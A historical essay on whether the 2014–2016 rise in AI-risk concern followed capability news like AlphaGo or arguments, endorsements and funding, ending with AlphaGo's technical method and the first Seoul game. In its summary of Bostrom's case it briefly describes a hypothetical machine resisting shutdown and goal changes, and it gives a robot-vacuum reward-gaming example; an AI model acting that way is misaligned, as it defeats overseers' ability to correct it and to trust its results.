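# AlphaGo's 2016 victory as a test of whether AI-risk concern depended on news of AI progress

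## The question and what AlphaGo can test

DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google, built the computer program AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, then one of the best professional players in the world, by four games to one. Several prominent people in the West had already been warning about AI risk for most of two years. AI risk here means the possibility that advanced AI causes a global catastrophe, either because people lose control of it or because somebody misuses it. It doesn't include job losses or other harms from present systems. Scholars still dispute how real the risk is. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers, call the idea that AI could surpass human control "highly contested" and find many of the claims about it bold and poorly supported.

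That dispute can stay open here, because the question is a historical one. Why did concern about AI risk rise when it did, and did it need news of AI progress to keep rising? AlphaGo bears on this because of its place in the sequence of events:

- July 2014: the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that machines far smarter than people could end human control of the future.
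- 2–5 January 2015: AI researchers and writers on AI risk meet at a conference in Puerto Rico.
- July 2015: the organisers of that conference announce a first large round of research grants, mostly with Elon Musk's money.
- 27 January 2016: a paper in *Nature* discloses that AlphaGo beat a professional player, Fan Hui, the previous October (the January announcement).
- 9–15 March 2016: AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol in Seoul (the Seoul match).

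The book, the conference and the grants were part of the 2014–2015 wave, the rise in public and elite concern between the publication of Bostrom's book and the end of 2015. The January announcement and the Seoul match were capability news, meaning publicly reported results showing that AI can do something it could not do before.

Six organisations recur in this story. The founding years below come from the *Timeline of AI safety*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, worked on making smarter-than-human AI do what its makers intend. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, studied threats to humanity's survival, including advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which the physicist Max Tegmark and others started in 2014, organised the Puerto Rico conference and ran the 2015 grants. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that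 gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, made AI risk a priority in 2016 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, set out to "solve intelligence" (Dean 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*). OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit AI laboratory, with Musk among its backers.

### Two explanations

The capability explanation holds that concern rose because AI visibly improved, and that concern depends on more such results. People set aside a danger that seems a century away, and reconsider the arguments when a result makes it seem closer. The AI researcher David Krueger describes such a change in *Diary of a Doomer*. In late 2012 Krueger watched an online course by Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had just won the leading image-recognition contest with a deep neural network. Before the course, Krueger thought human-like AI was probably at least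 a century away. In an afternoon that estimate fell to "a couple of decades", and the change decided Krueger's career.

Some machine learning researchers saw the public alarm of 2014 the same way. *Machine Learning Futures* (2016), a researcher's blog post from ten days before the January announcement, recalls a banquet after the field's main conference in December 2014. The people at the table agreed that they should join the public debate because their own methods had "instigated these fears". *Rise of the Machines* (Le Roux, 2016), an AFP news agency report published during the Seoul match, quotes experts who linked the news directly to concern about AI. They said AlphaGo's 3–0 lead showed that AI was moving faster than most had thought, and therefore showed the need to keep it under human control.

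According to the ideas explanation, concern rose because of arguments, books, endorsements and organised meetings, and would have grown without new capability news. The purest statement of this view is MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), by its director Nate Soares. Soares says that fewer than five people worked full-time on making advanced AI safe in mid-2014. He places the turning point at the Puerto Rico conference, where he had expected to spend his time answering objections but found quick consensus that the problem deserved work. An open letter followed, then a $10 million donation from Musk. Soares mentions no AI results in this account. *2015 in review* (Malo, 2016), which appeared after the Seoul match, also attributes the growth of interest in 2015 to Bostrom's book and the conference.

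Both sets of witnesses have a stake in their own explanation. Soares was writing just before a MIRI fundraiser, and he thanked donors for supporting the early summits and blogs that he suggested had created the momentum. Machine learning researchers may find it natural to think that their own results got people talking.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, provides better evidence because he published a long critique of MIRI in 2012 and later changed his mind. His September 2016 piece for Open Philanthropy, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives his reasons in order of weight. He had doubted MIRI's arguments mainly because so few people with relevant expertise endorsed them, which suggested that experts knew of a good rebuttal. His "most dramatic update" came when *Superintelligence* was published and no such rebuttal followed, and the Puerto Rico conference was "another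 major update". He places growing excitement about deep learning (the training of large neural networks) among the secondary factors.

Karnofsky had skimmed the book before publication, found its message much the same as MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. The arguments were not new to him, and he was moved by how other people received them. That still fits the ideas explanation, which counts endorsements and meetings as causes, but it means his change of view depended less on reasoning and more on social permission to take the arguments seriously. Deep learning also influenced him on one point. He had supposed that future AI would be more like a tool that answers questions than an agent that pursues goals. The success of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward, made agents look easier to build than he had assumed.

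Mixed accounts like this are probably the most accurate. Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a scholarly history of the field, write that attention from both the book and the deep learning revolution served as a "rallying cry" for talent and funding, but they do not say how much each contributed. The two explanations make different predictions about whether concern about AI risk will respond to a large, well-publicised AI result, which anyone can check.

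### What each explanation predicts for 2016

AlphaGo's victory is such a result. It has a precise date, was reported worldwide, and surprised many people who knew the subject. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) says it came a decade earlier than many experts thought possible, though Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and has an interest in remembering it that way. The two explanations lead to different predictions about the months that followed.

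| Measure | Capability explanation | Ideas explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Public attention to AI risk | Jumps in late January and March 2016 and stays above its 2015 level | Go fills the news for a while; talk of catastrophe keeps to its earlier path |
| New safety funding | Awards decided after March exceed what funders had already planned, and new funders appear | Awards continue along the path that the commitments of 2015 had set |
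| Stated reasons for decisions | Funders and newcomers cite AlphaGo or results like it | They cite arguments, endorsements and meetings |
| Timelines | Shorten, and the people who shorten them most also do most | May shorten as well, with little change in what people do |

Each row has a difficulty that is easy to miss. In the attention row, coverage of AlphaGo is not in itself coverage of AI risk, so a front-page story about a Go match counts only if it also discusses the question of controlling AI, as Le Roux's did.

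Safety funding (money for research or policy work intended to reduce AI risk) was already growing before 2016, so a further rise by itself supports neither side. The evidence would support the capability explanation only if funding grew more than it would have from the earlier commitments alone.

Stated reasons are the most direct evidence of why someone changed their mind, but they are also the easiest to revise afterwards. A funder who has to justify spending several million dollars will prefer to cite a careful book and a conference of professors, even if AlphaGo's victory caused the worry. Still, if someone tries to list every influence on a change of mind and leaves AlphaGo out, that is some evidence that it wasn't an influence. Karnofsky's September 2016 account tries to list them all, and its part on AI does not mention AlphaGo.

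Changes in timelines, the estimates of how long it will be until AI matches or exceeds people at most work, are weaker evidence for choosing between the explanations than they seem. A surprising result should shorten anyone's timelines, whatever first made that person worry. The explanations differ only on what happens next. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) describes how one funder connected timelines to its concern about AI risk. The post put the chance of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, at 10 percent or more within 20 years. Karnofsky writes that without that belief, AI risk would probably still have been a focus area for the funder, but a lower priority. He dates the change in his own timelines to 2015, before AlphaGo was public.

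### What the order of events rules out

AlphaGo cannot have caused the 2014–2015 wave, because even its private games against Fan Hui, in October 2015, came after the book, the conference and the grants. By the end of that year, FLI's annual review, *2015* (Conn, 2015), was already celebrating a *Washington Post* article arguing that the movement had just gone mainstream.

This order of events shows that concern could rise without AlphaGo, which nobody denies. It doesn't show whether concern could have risen without any news of AI progress, because several years of advances in image and speech recognition preceded Bostrom's book.

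We can use AlphaGo's victory to test whether people who might worry about AI risk, or fund work on it, reacted to major news of AI progress in the spring of 2016. To draw conclusions about what caused the earlier wave of concern, we must also assume that people in 2014 responded to such news in about the same way. There is reason to doubt this, because most of them had not yet encountered the arguments about AI risk in 2014, and many had by 2016.

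### Why a weak response would not settle the matter

Suppose the record shows little change after March 2016. A defender of the capability explanation has four replies, all of them respectable.

Saturation is the state in which the people open to persuasion have already been persuaded, so further news moves few of them. If the 2014–2015 wave had persuaded everyone who was open to it, there would have been nobody left for AlphaGo to convince, however well news of that kind works in general. In early 2015 Karnofsky worried that the events that had convinced him might have convinced other donors too, and that the cause was therefore no longer neglected. After looking into it, he judged the cause "highly neglected" in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written two months after the Seoul match, with room for more money at several organisations and far less technical work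 under way than the open questions called for. Saturation looks even less plausible among AI researchers. Krueger remembers that in 2016 strangers at conferences would hear that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, say "That's cool", and go on to describe their own work. Plenty of people remained unpersuaded, but it is harder to say how many of them were open to persuasion. Whether saturation had occurred depends on that number, which may differ a good deal between donors, journalists and scientists.

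Grant money is also often spent a year or more after it is awarded. FLI's programme ran for three years, so some of what researchers spent in 2016 and 2017 was money that FLI had promised before anyone outside DeepMind knew of AlphaGo. Anyone who counts spending will therefore credit AlphaGo with growth it did not cause and miss growth that it did. Counting by award date partly fixes this, but funders can also take a long time to decide. Open Philanthropy began a brief investigation of AI risk in January 2014 and, as GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* records, paused it to wait for the Puerto Rico conference. It announced AI risk as a major priority only in May 2016, sixteen months after that conference. A foundation that first took notice during the Seoul match and moved at the same speed would have reached the same point in July 2017. Even then, the first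 year's effort might not have shown in the accounts, since Karnofsky described the 2016 commitment as a bet of senior staff time more than of money.

Some changes of belief don't affect funding. The Future of Life Institute published an article on AlphaGo in which Victoria Krakovna, one of its co-founders, took the result as a sign that AI was progressing faster than many experts had anticipated. She reasoned that because AlphaGo combined existing components, general AI might require fewer new breakthroughs than people had believed. The capability explanation predicts a shift in this direction, but someone who already devotes her time to the problem has little left to change in her behavior. The same article reported that AI researchers did not think AlphaGo would soon lead to humanity's destruction, and it discussed jobs as the more immediate worry.

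Beliefs about timelines drift for reasons unrelated to news. Some years after AlphaGo's victory, Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, observed in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that people in the AI-risk community had come to think very short timelines less likely over the preceding three years. He doubted that evidence could fully explain the change. A shift in timelines after March 2016 therefore can't be attributed to AlphaGo on timing alone.

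The fourth reply seems the most damaging to the test, because earlier news of AI progress may already have prompted the concern. Karnofsky's background post of May 2016 lists AlphaGo as one of four examples of recent progress, and the others are older and in some ways more impressive. In the main image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015, against 5.1 percent for a trained human. (An error here means that the right label was not among the system's five best guesses.) In the 2012 contest, which changed Krueger's plans, the rate fell by 9.4 points, when about 3 points a year was normal. Error in transcribing telephone speech fell from about 24 percent in 2011 to about 8 percent in 2015. Also in 2015, a single learning system reached roughly human scores on many Atari video games without separate tuning for each. Karnofsky calls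 it "debatable" whether AlphaGo should have surprised anyone, given the money and hardware behind it. Someone who had followed those numbers and extrapolated from them would have learned little from a win at Go, so the capability explanation predicts that they would have stayed calm in March 2016.

### Why a strong response would not settle it either

A surge of concern after the Seoul match would support the capability explanation, but less strongly than it might seem. Audiences that already know the arguments react more strongly to the same news, so the arguments could account for part of the surge.

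Krueger's afternoon in 2012 is an example. He had believed since 2007, when a fellow student introduced him to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's ideas, that the creation of AI would be the most important event in human history. He also already feared that competition would push people to replace themselves with machines, so Hinton's result bore on concerns he already had. In 2013 he joined the deep learning group at the University of Montreal, whose members understood the result far better than he did, but he found that they had hardly thought about where it might lead. When he told them over drinks that superhuman AI would probably "eat the earth", they looked at him as if he were crazy. By Krueger's account, his colleagues began to argue seriously about the risk once newspapers were covering *Superintelligence* and they felt they had to defend their field.

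The reporters covering AlphaGo in March 2016 were in a similar position to Krueger in 2012. The 2014–2015 wave had left them with a vocabulary, a famous book and a list of people to call. If the match had taken place in 2013, a story like Le Roux's might well have been about chess computers and the future of leisure.

If news of AI progress and earlier exposure to ideas about AI risk roughly multiply each other's effects on concern, it makes no sense to ask what share each contributed. A surge in concern in 2016 would show that capability news can trigger concern in people already familiar with those ideas. It would be more useful to know who responded than how many did. Newly worried people who had never heard of Bostrom or the open letter would be strong evidence for the capability explanation, while existing donors who gave somewhat more would be much weaker evidence.

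### How far one observation can move the odds

A small calculation shows how all this affects the strength of the test. The numbers are invented, and only their relations matter. The calculation starts with someone who considers the two explanations equally likely, which means odds of 1 to 1. The observation is whether concern about AI risk accelerated in 2016.

On the capability explanation an acceleration is more likely than not, but the four replies above leave plenty of room for none. Say the probability of no acceleration is 0.4. On the ideas explanation no acceleration is the ordinary expectation, with some allowance for prepared audiences. Say 0.8. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then says to multiply the prior odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

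odds of ideas to capability = (1 / 1) × (0.8 / 0.4) = 2 to 1

Observing no acceleration therefore raises the probability of the ideas explanation from one half to two thirds. A reader who began at 4 to 1 in favour of the capability explanation would still favour it, at 2 to 1. The four replies make the test much weaker. Without them, the probability of no acceleration under the capability explanation might be 0.1, and the same observation would move even odds to 8 to 1 in favour of the ideas explanation, instead of 2 to 1.

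Observing an acceleration instead would be a little stronger as evidence on these numbers. Its probability is 0.6 under the capability explanation and 0.2 under the ideas explanation, which favors capability by 3 to 1. But 0.2 is a low estimate, which makes the test look more informative. If prepared audiences react as readily as Krueger did, the probability may be closer to 0.4, which would reduce the ratio to 1.5 to 1.

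The four measures (attention, funding, stated reasons and timelines) are not independent, so we cannot run the calculation once for each and multiply the results to reach 16 to 1. Their weaknesses do differ in part. The delay between award and spending distorts the funding figures but not the newspaper coverage, and a change of belief that never affects a budget may still appear in what people wrote at the time. But saturation and earlier capability news would hold down all four measures at once. More evidence from 2016 cannot remove those two doubts. Only other AI results, which reached the public when it was more or less prepared for them, can help with that.

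## Concern and commitments before AlphaGo, 2014 to 2015

On 1 May 2014, two months before Bostrom's book appeared, The Independent published *Stephen Hawking*, an opinion article by the physicist Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. They warned that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and possibly the last. They compared the response to AI to hearing that aliens would land in a few decades and just promising to leave the lights on. They complained that hardly anyone worked seriously on the problem outside a few nonprofit institutes such as FLI and MIRI.

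The film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, prompted their warning, but they also argued from recent results, including self-driving cars, the computer that won *Jeopardy!* and phone assistants such as Siri. They expected these to seem minor compared with what the coming decades would bring. So even the earliest of the warnings combines an argument about the far future with news of recent AI progress.

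### A book and its famous readers

*Superintelligence* followed in July. Burden et al. summarise the two main claims in Bostrom's case. The first is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable machine could have goals that people would disapprove of. The second is that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and stop people from changing the goal. Bostrom's example is a machine built to make paperclips that turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. The argument doesn't depend on any particular AI result, and Bostrom deliberately defined superintelligence without specifying how it might be built.

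Little of this was new. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates the paperclip example to a 2003 paper by Bostrom and the claim about self-preservation to a 2008 paper by the researcher Steve Omohundro. This is a problem for the ideas explanation, because arguments that could raise concern by themselves could have done so years earlier. By 2014, either the arguments were being presented better and reaching more influential readers, or AI had improved enough for people to listen.

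The book certainly found well-placed readers. Musk recommended it on Twitter on 2 August 2014, as Live Science's *Elon Musk* records, and Gates praised it too. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) called its effect on the discussion of AI "outsized", and added that some would say fear-mongering. Burden et al. are more careful, and say only that the publicity may have contributed to the later growth in research and funding. Three warnings then made headlines within about three months:

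- 24 October 2014: Musk tells an audience at MIT that AI is probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence, and compares building it to "summoning the demon" (Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*).
- 2 December 2014: Hawking says that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" (BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*).
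- 28 January 2015: Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, writes on Reddit that he is "in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence" (Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*).

Musk, Gates and Hawking were all answering questions, and none of them was reacting to a particular result. An audience member questioned Musk, a Reddit user asked Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and the BBC asked Hawking about his new speech software, which used a basic form of AI. City AM's *Stephen Hawking* added its own link between Hawking's remark and the news, citing a June 2014 report that a program had passed the Turing test by fooling enough human judges into taking it for a person.

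Gates's answer shows how one endorsement can lead to another. He said he agreed with Musk "and some others" and did not understand why some people weren't concerned. He also expected the danger to come a few decades after machines began taking over many jobs, so he can hardly have been concerned because he thought it was close.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

About 80 people attended the Future of Life Institute (FLI) conference in San Juan in January 2015. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme and guest list. DeepMind's three founders (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) sat on the organising committee with Russell, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. FLI shared the costs and organising work with Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The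 organisers excluded the press and did not allow remarks to be shared without permission.

The four themes were economics, law, how and when people might create human-level AI, and whether to expect an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves its own design and rapidly becomes far more capable. Bostrom and Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, and Legg sat on its panel with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. Google's general counsel joined the discussion of law.

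According to Conn, few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference, and by the end essentially everyone there had signed an open letter. Conn worked for FLI, which had chosen whom to invite, so the near-unanimity is weak evidence of what the wider field thought. Open Philanthropy, whose staff attended, had less reason to flatter the organisers. It thought the meeting had drawn prominent people with no earlier interest in the subject and led many of them to take it more seriously.

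FLI released the letter on 11 January with over 70 signatures, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Thousands more signed during the year. The early names included Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and Horvitz. The full list in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) also includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three best-known researchers in deep learning.

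The letter these people signed is very mild, and the words "superintelligence", "extinction" and "catastrophe" do not appear in it. They observe that AI research "is progressing steadily", that the benefits could be huge, and that it is worth studying how to get them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They recommend research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and explain that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

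The attached list of research topics is just as broad. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) begins with unemployment and inequality, then covers liability for self-driving car crashes, autonomous weapons and privacy. Its technical topics include systems that meet their specifications but still do the wrong thing. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible could keep emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt forever. A separate section at the end covers AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks, and its claim is also modest. Russell and colleagues write that researchers disagree widely about the chance of building such AI, but few would confidently call it negligible. They argue that this is enough to justify a modest investment, just as a small chance of fire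 justifies home insurance.

A computer scientist who cared only about buggy software or lost jobs could sign all of this in good conscience. Horvitz, the clearest case, helped organise the conference and signed the letter. Later that month he said that he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks, according to The Week's *Bill Gates*. The number of signatures therefore measures support for a kind of research and is weak evidence of how many signatories believed in AI risk, though newspapers and donors could easily read it as a count of those who did.

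The letter also contains evidence for the capability explanation. Its signatories gave "the progress in AI research" as the reason the work was timely, and listed speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and several other successes. In FLI's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, Galef (2015) called this "rapid progress". The signatories had written "steadily", which suggests they were responding to a slow accumulation of results more than to any one of them.

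### Musk's gift and the first grant round

On 15 January 2015, four days after the letter came out, FLI announced Musk's gift of $10 million for a research programme. Conn writes that Musk had already told the conference about it. Musk gave the letter as his reason, saying "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", and added that he agreed with them (Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The gift is a clear example of an endorsement leading to funding, although at least one signatory understood the letter quite differently from Musk.

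FLI opened its call for proposals a week later, on 22 January. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) lists about $6 million in funding, with grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for projects and $500,000 to $1.5 million for a new centre on AI policy. Work that only made AI more capable did not qualify. FLI gave priority to research that would still matter if AI far surpassed its abilities at the time, including work on near-term problems whose solutions looked like first steps toward long-term ones. It expected to spend about half the money on computer science and a fifth on policy, with the rest going to law, ethics, economics and education.

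Nearly 300 applicants for project grants sent summaries of 300 to 500 words by the 1 March deadline. A panel screened the summaries and invited some applicants to write full proposals of up to 15 pages by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially, and a second panel met in late June to choose the recipients. FLI announced the awards on 1 July.

Kumar's press release gives the total as about $7 million for 37 teams. This is consistent with the funding available, since Musk's share of this round was capped at $6 million and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, for a maximum of just under $7.2 million. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) planned to keep the remaining $4 million of the programme for whichever areas turned out to be most promising. A later FLI page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, puts the first round at $6.5 million for the same number of recipients. FLI doesn't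 explain the difference, though cuts at its yearly reviews could account for it.

The projects varied as much as the letter did. Three teams studied how an AI system might learn what people want by watching them, and MIRI received money to work on keeping superintelligent systems in line with human values. Another group proposed to map the ways people might build superintelligence, using fault trees, which engineers use to trace how failures combine. Other projects were further from AI risk. A Stanford researcher studied AI's effects on the economy, and the Computing Research Association was to hold a one-day summit in Washington on AI and the future of work. Some of the $7 million was therefore not strictly safety funding, so the total is best treated as an upper limit on the amount that was.

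Many of the awards were small. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, reported a grant of $49,310 to an AI forecasting project, enough to fund a part-time researcher for about another year. The largest award went to the policy centre, which Oxford and Cambridge would run together. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* put the centre's award at $1.5 million, the top of the permitted range and about a fifth of the round. Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) gave the sum as £1 million, to be divided between the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER. Oxford expected its institute to become the largest in the world working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human machines, which shows how little money the field had.

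### DeepMind as a rival cause

So far the record favours the ideas explanation, since a book, a meeting and a letter came before the money, and the donor cited the letter. But DeepMind was making news in the same years. In December 2013 it released a paper on a program that learned to play seven Atari games from only the pixels on the screen and the score. By trial and error, the program learned to estimate how many points would eventually follow from each move, and it mostly chose the move with the highest estimate. Google bought DeepMind the next month. In February 2015 *Nature* published a fuller version with 49 games, and Karnofsky later listed this Atari result among recent advances.

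The *Nature* paper came too late to have caused the warnings, the letter or Musk's gift. The first Atari paper and the purchase came early enough, since both preceded Hawking's article and Bostrom's book. A large company paying for a small laboratory with no products may have impressed people who would never read either paper.

The best evidence that DeepMind mattered comes from Musk, who had invested in the company before Google bought it. In June 2014, a month before *Superintelligence* was published, he told CNBC that he put money into AI companies to "keep an eye" on the technology, because he saw a potentially dangerous outcome (quoted in a Manchester University compilation of press reports). The book therefore cannot have started his worry, although he may have met its arguments earlier. In November he posted a comment on the website Edge that soon disappeared. International Business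 Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* quoted him as saying that something seriously dangerous could happen within five years, or ten at most, and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had "no idea" how fast the field was moving. Dataconomy also quoted him as saying that he had never raised the issue "until recent months".

Two months later, Musk explained his $10 million donation by pointing to the agreement of researchers. The two statements are compatible, since watching DeepMind may have made him worry, and the letter may have persuaded him that there were respectable scientists he could fund. His reason for giving therefore supports the ideas explanation, while his reason for being afraid supports the explanation based on progress in AI.

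Musk's case doesn't quite fit the capability explanation either, because that explanation concerns results that reach the public, and he was describing what an insider could see. Progress may have first alarmed a few people close to the laboratories, whose endorsements then alarmed everyone else. DeepMind's founders could have played a similar part when they helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference. On this account, the public responds to famous people, as the ideas explanation holds, but those people would have stayed quiet if AI had not been improving.

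The abstract of one project that FLI funded, on teaching machines to avoid harmful side effects, also cites impressive results in robotics, self-driving cars and Atari games as the reason the work had become critical. Researchers know that a grant proposal should sound timely, so this is weaker evidence than Musk's comment. Still, that doesn't make the ideas explanation right by default. The book and the conference have exact dates, so it is easy to see what followed them, whereas progress in AI was spread over several years and its effects would be hard to see in a chronology even if they were large.

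### What funders had promised by the end of 2015

In December 2015 the University of Cambridge announced the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. The grant was about twice the size of the FLI round, though the centre's subject was again broader than AI risk. OpenAI opened the same month.

Some of these promises were firmer than others. The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) *Grants Timeline* (2015) scheduled the first payments for 1 September 2015 and the end of the longest grants for 31 August 2018, but payment for the later years was conditional. In its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), FLI told applicants that a committee would review each project annually and would probably end some grants, shrink others and enlarge a few. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) confirms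 that most "multi-year" awards were a series of one-year grants. Musk's money came in equal installments of $2 million a year, so on a strict reading only about a third of his share of the round could no longer be withdrawn when *Nature* published the AlphaGo paper.

The strict reading matters less than it seems, because renewal depended on whether a project was going well, which a Go match did not affect. But FLI had not yet chosen who would get the $4 million reserve, so AlphaGo could still have influenced that choice.

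| Date | Commitment | Irrevocable before 27 January 2016? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2015 | Musk gives $10 million to FLI's programme | In part; about $4 million still had no recipient |
| 1 July 2015 | FLI awards about $7 million to 37 projects, including Open Philanthropy's contribution | First-year payments only; later years depended on annual review |
| 1 July 2015 | Of that sum, $1.5 million goes to the Oxford–Cambridge policy centre | First-year payment only, under the same rules |
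| December 2015 | Leverhulme Trust funds the Cambridge centre with £10 million | Yes as an award, though nearly all the spending lay ahead |

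## AlphaGo's results and how surprising they were, October 2015 to March 2016

In October 2015, a month after FLI's first grant payments were due, Fan Hui went to DeepMind's London office to play ten games of Go against AlphaGo. How much the results should have changed anyone's mind about AI depends on how hard Go was for computers and what people who followed computer Go already expected.

### Why Go was hard for computers

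Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround empty space and capture each other's stones. The rules are simple, but the number of possible games is enormous. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the *Nature* paper that disclosed AlphaGo, estimate that a Go player has about 250 legal moves to choose from and that a game lasts about 150 moves. For chess the figures are about 35 and 80. Multiplying out the choices gives a rough count of the possible games:

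chess: 35^80 ≈ 10^123

Go: 250^150 ≈ 10^360

A machine beat the world chess champion in 1997, but the best Go players stayed ahead of machines for almost two more decades. The difference in size between the games doesn't fully explain the delay, because no computer can search every possibility in either one. Chess programs instead look some moves ahead and score the position they reach. Programmers could write a good scoring formula for chess, where a queen is worth more than a pawn. In Go, all the stones are alike and the worth of each depends on the stones around it, so specialists believed that a good formula was impossible to write.

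From 2006 the best programs avoided the problem with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays a position out to the end many times, with quick and partly random moves, and counts how often each side wins. It spends more of these playouts on the moves that have done best so far. This brought Go programs to the level of strong amateurs. Crazy Stone and Zen, the two best commercial programs, reached 6 dan on KGS, an online Go server. (Dan are the ranks for strong players. Amateurs have one scale and professionals another, which runs from 1 to 9.)

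### How AlphaGo chose a move

DeepMind kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network. A policy network picks out promising moves, so the search can ignore most of the 250 or so possible moves. A value network estimates who is winning, so the search can stop before the end of the game.

DeepMind first trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from their games. It got 57 percent right on positions it had not seen, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier system. The network then played over a million games against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. This took one day on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), and the improved network beat the original in more than 80 percent of their games. It also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi,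 the strongest open-source program, without looking ahead. An earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11 percent.

The value network was harder to train. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised who had won each one, because successive positions differ by a single stone and share the same result. DeepMind therefore generated about 30 million self-play games and took only one position from each.

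During a match, the search runs through possible continuations again and again. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the continuations tried so far through that move. P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move that the policy network likes therefore gets early attention, which fades unless the results are good. When the search reaches a new position, it scores the position as

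V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

where v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of one quick playout, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. DeepMind set λ to 0.5, so the two counted equally. AlphaGo then plays the move that the search has tried most often.

This search worked better with the policy network trained only on human moves than with the stronger version improved by self-play. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a more varied set of good moves, while self-play trains the network to favour a single move. Self-play therefore helped mostly through the value network, which learned from the stronger version's games.

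Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined thousands of times more positions in that match than AlphaGo did against Fan. It also relied on a scoring formula written by hand, whereas AlphaGo used general learning methods. In the company's public announcement, *AlphaGo*, Hassabis (2016) called this difference the most significant part of the result because such methods might carry over to other problems.

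### The games with Fan Hui

Fan was a 2-dan professional who had won the last three European championships. From 5 to 9 October he played two games a day, one formal and one informal. Each player had an hour plus some overtime in the formal games, but only 30 seconds a move after the first few moments in the informal ones. Fan had chosen these conditions, and both sides had agreed in advance that only the formal games would decide the match.

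AlphaGo won the first formal game by 2.5 points, and Fan resigned the other four. Fan won two of the five informal games, on the first and last days, so AlphaGo won eight of the ten games overall. The 5–0 score makes the gap between them look wider than it was. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo at 3,140 and Fan at 2,908 on the Elo scale, on which the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other. A player rated 232 points higher wins about 79 percent of games and sweeps five games only about 31 percent of the time.

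AlphaGo's style of play, as well as its score, impressed people. Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, reviewed the games and found it hard to tell which side was the computer, according to the association's *AlphaGo Match against Fan Hui*. Fan told *Nature* that AlphaGo was "very strong and stable, it seems like a wall".

DeepMind submitted its paper on 11 November, and *Nature* accepted it on 5 January. Later that month, Hassabis announced both the result and the match against Lee, a 9-dan professional who had won 18 international titles. Many Go players doubted that a win over Fan was much evidence of how AlphaGo would do against Lee.

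### The match in Seoul

Lee had predicted that he would win by a landslide. In the first game, on 9 March, many viewers thought he was in control until AlphaGo pulled ahead in the last 20 minutes. He resigned after 186 moves and said afterwards that AlphaGo had made one move that no human would have played.

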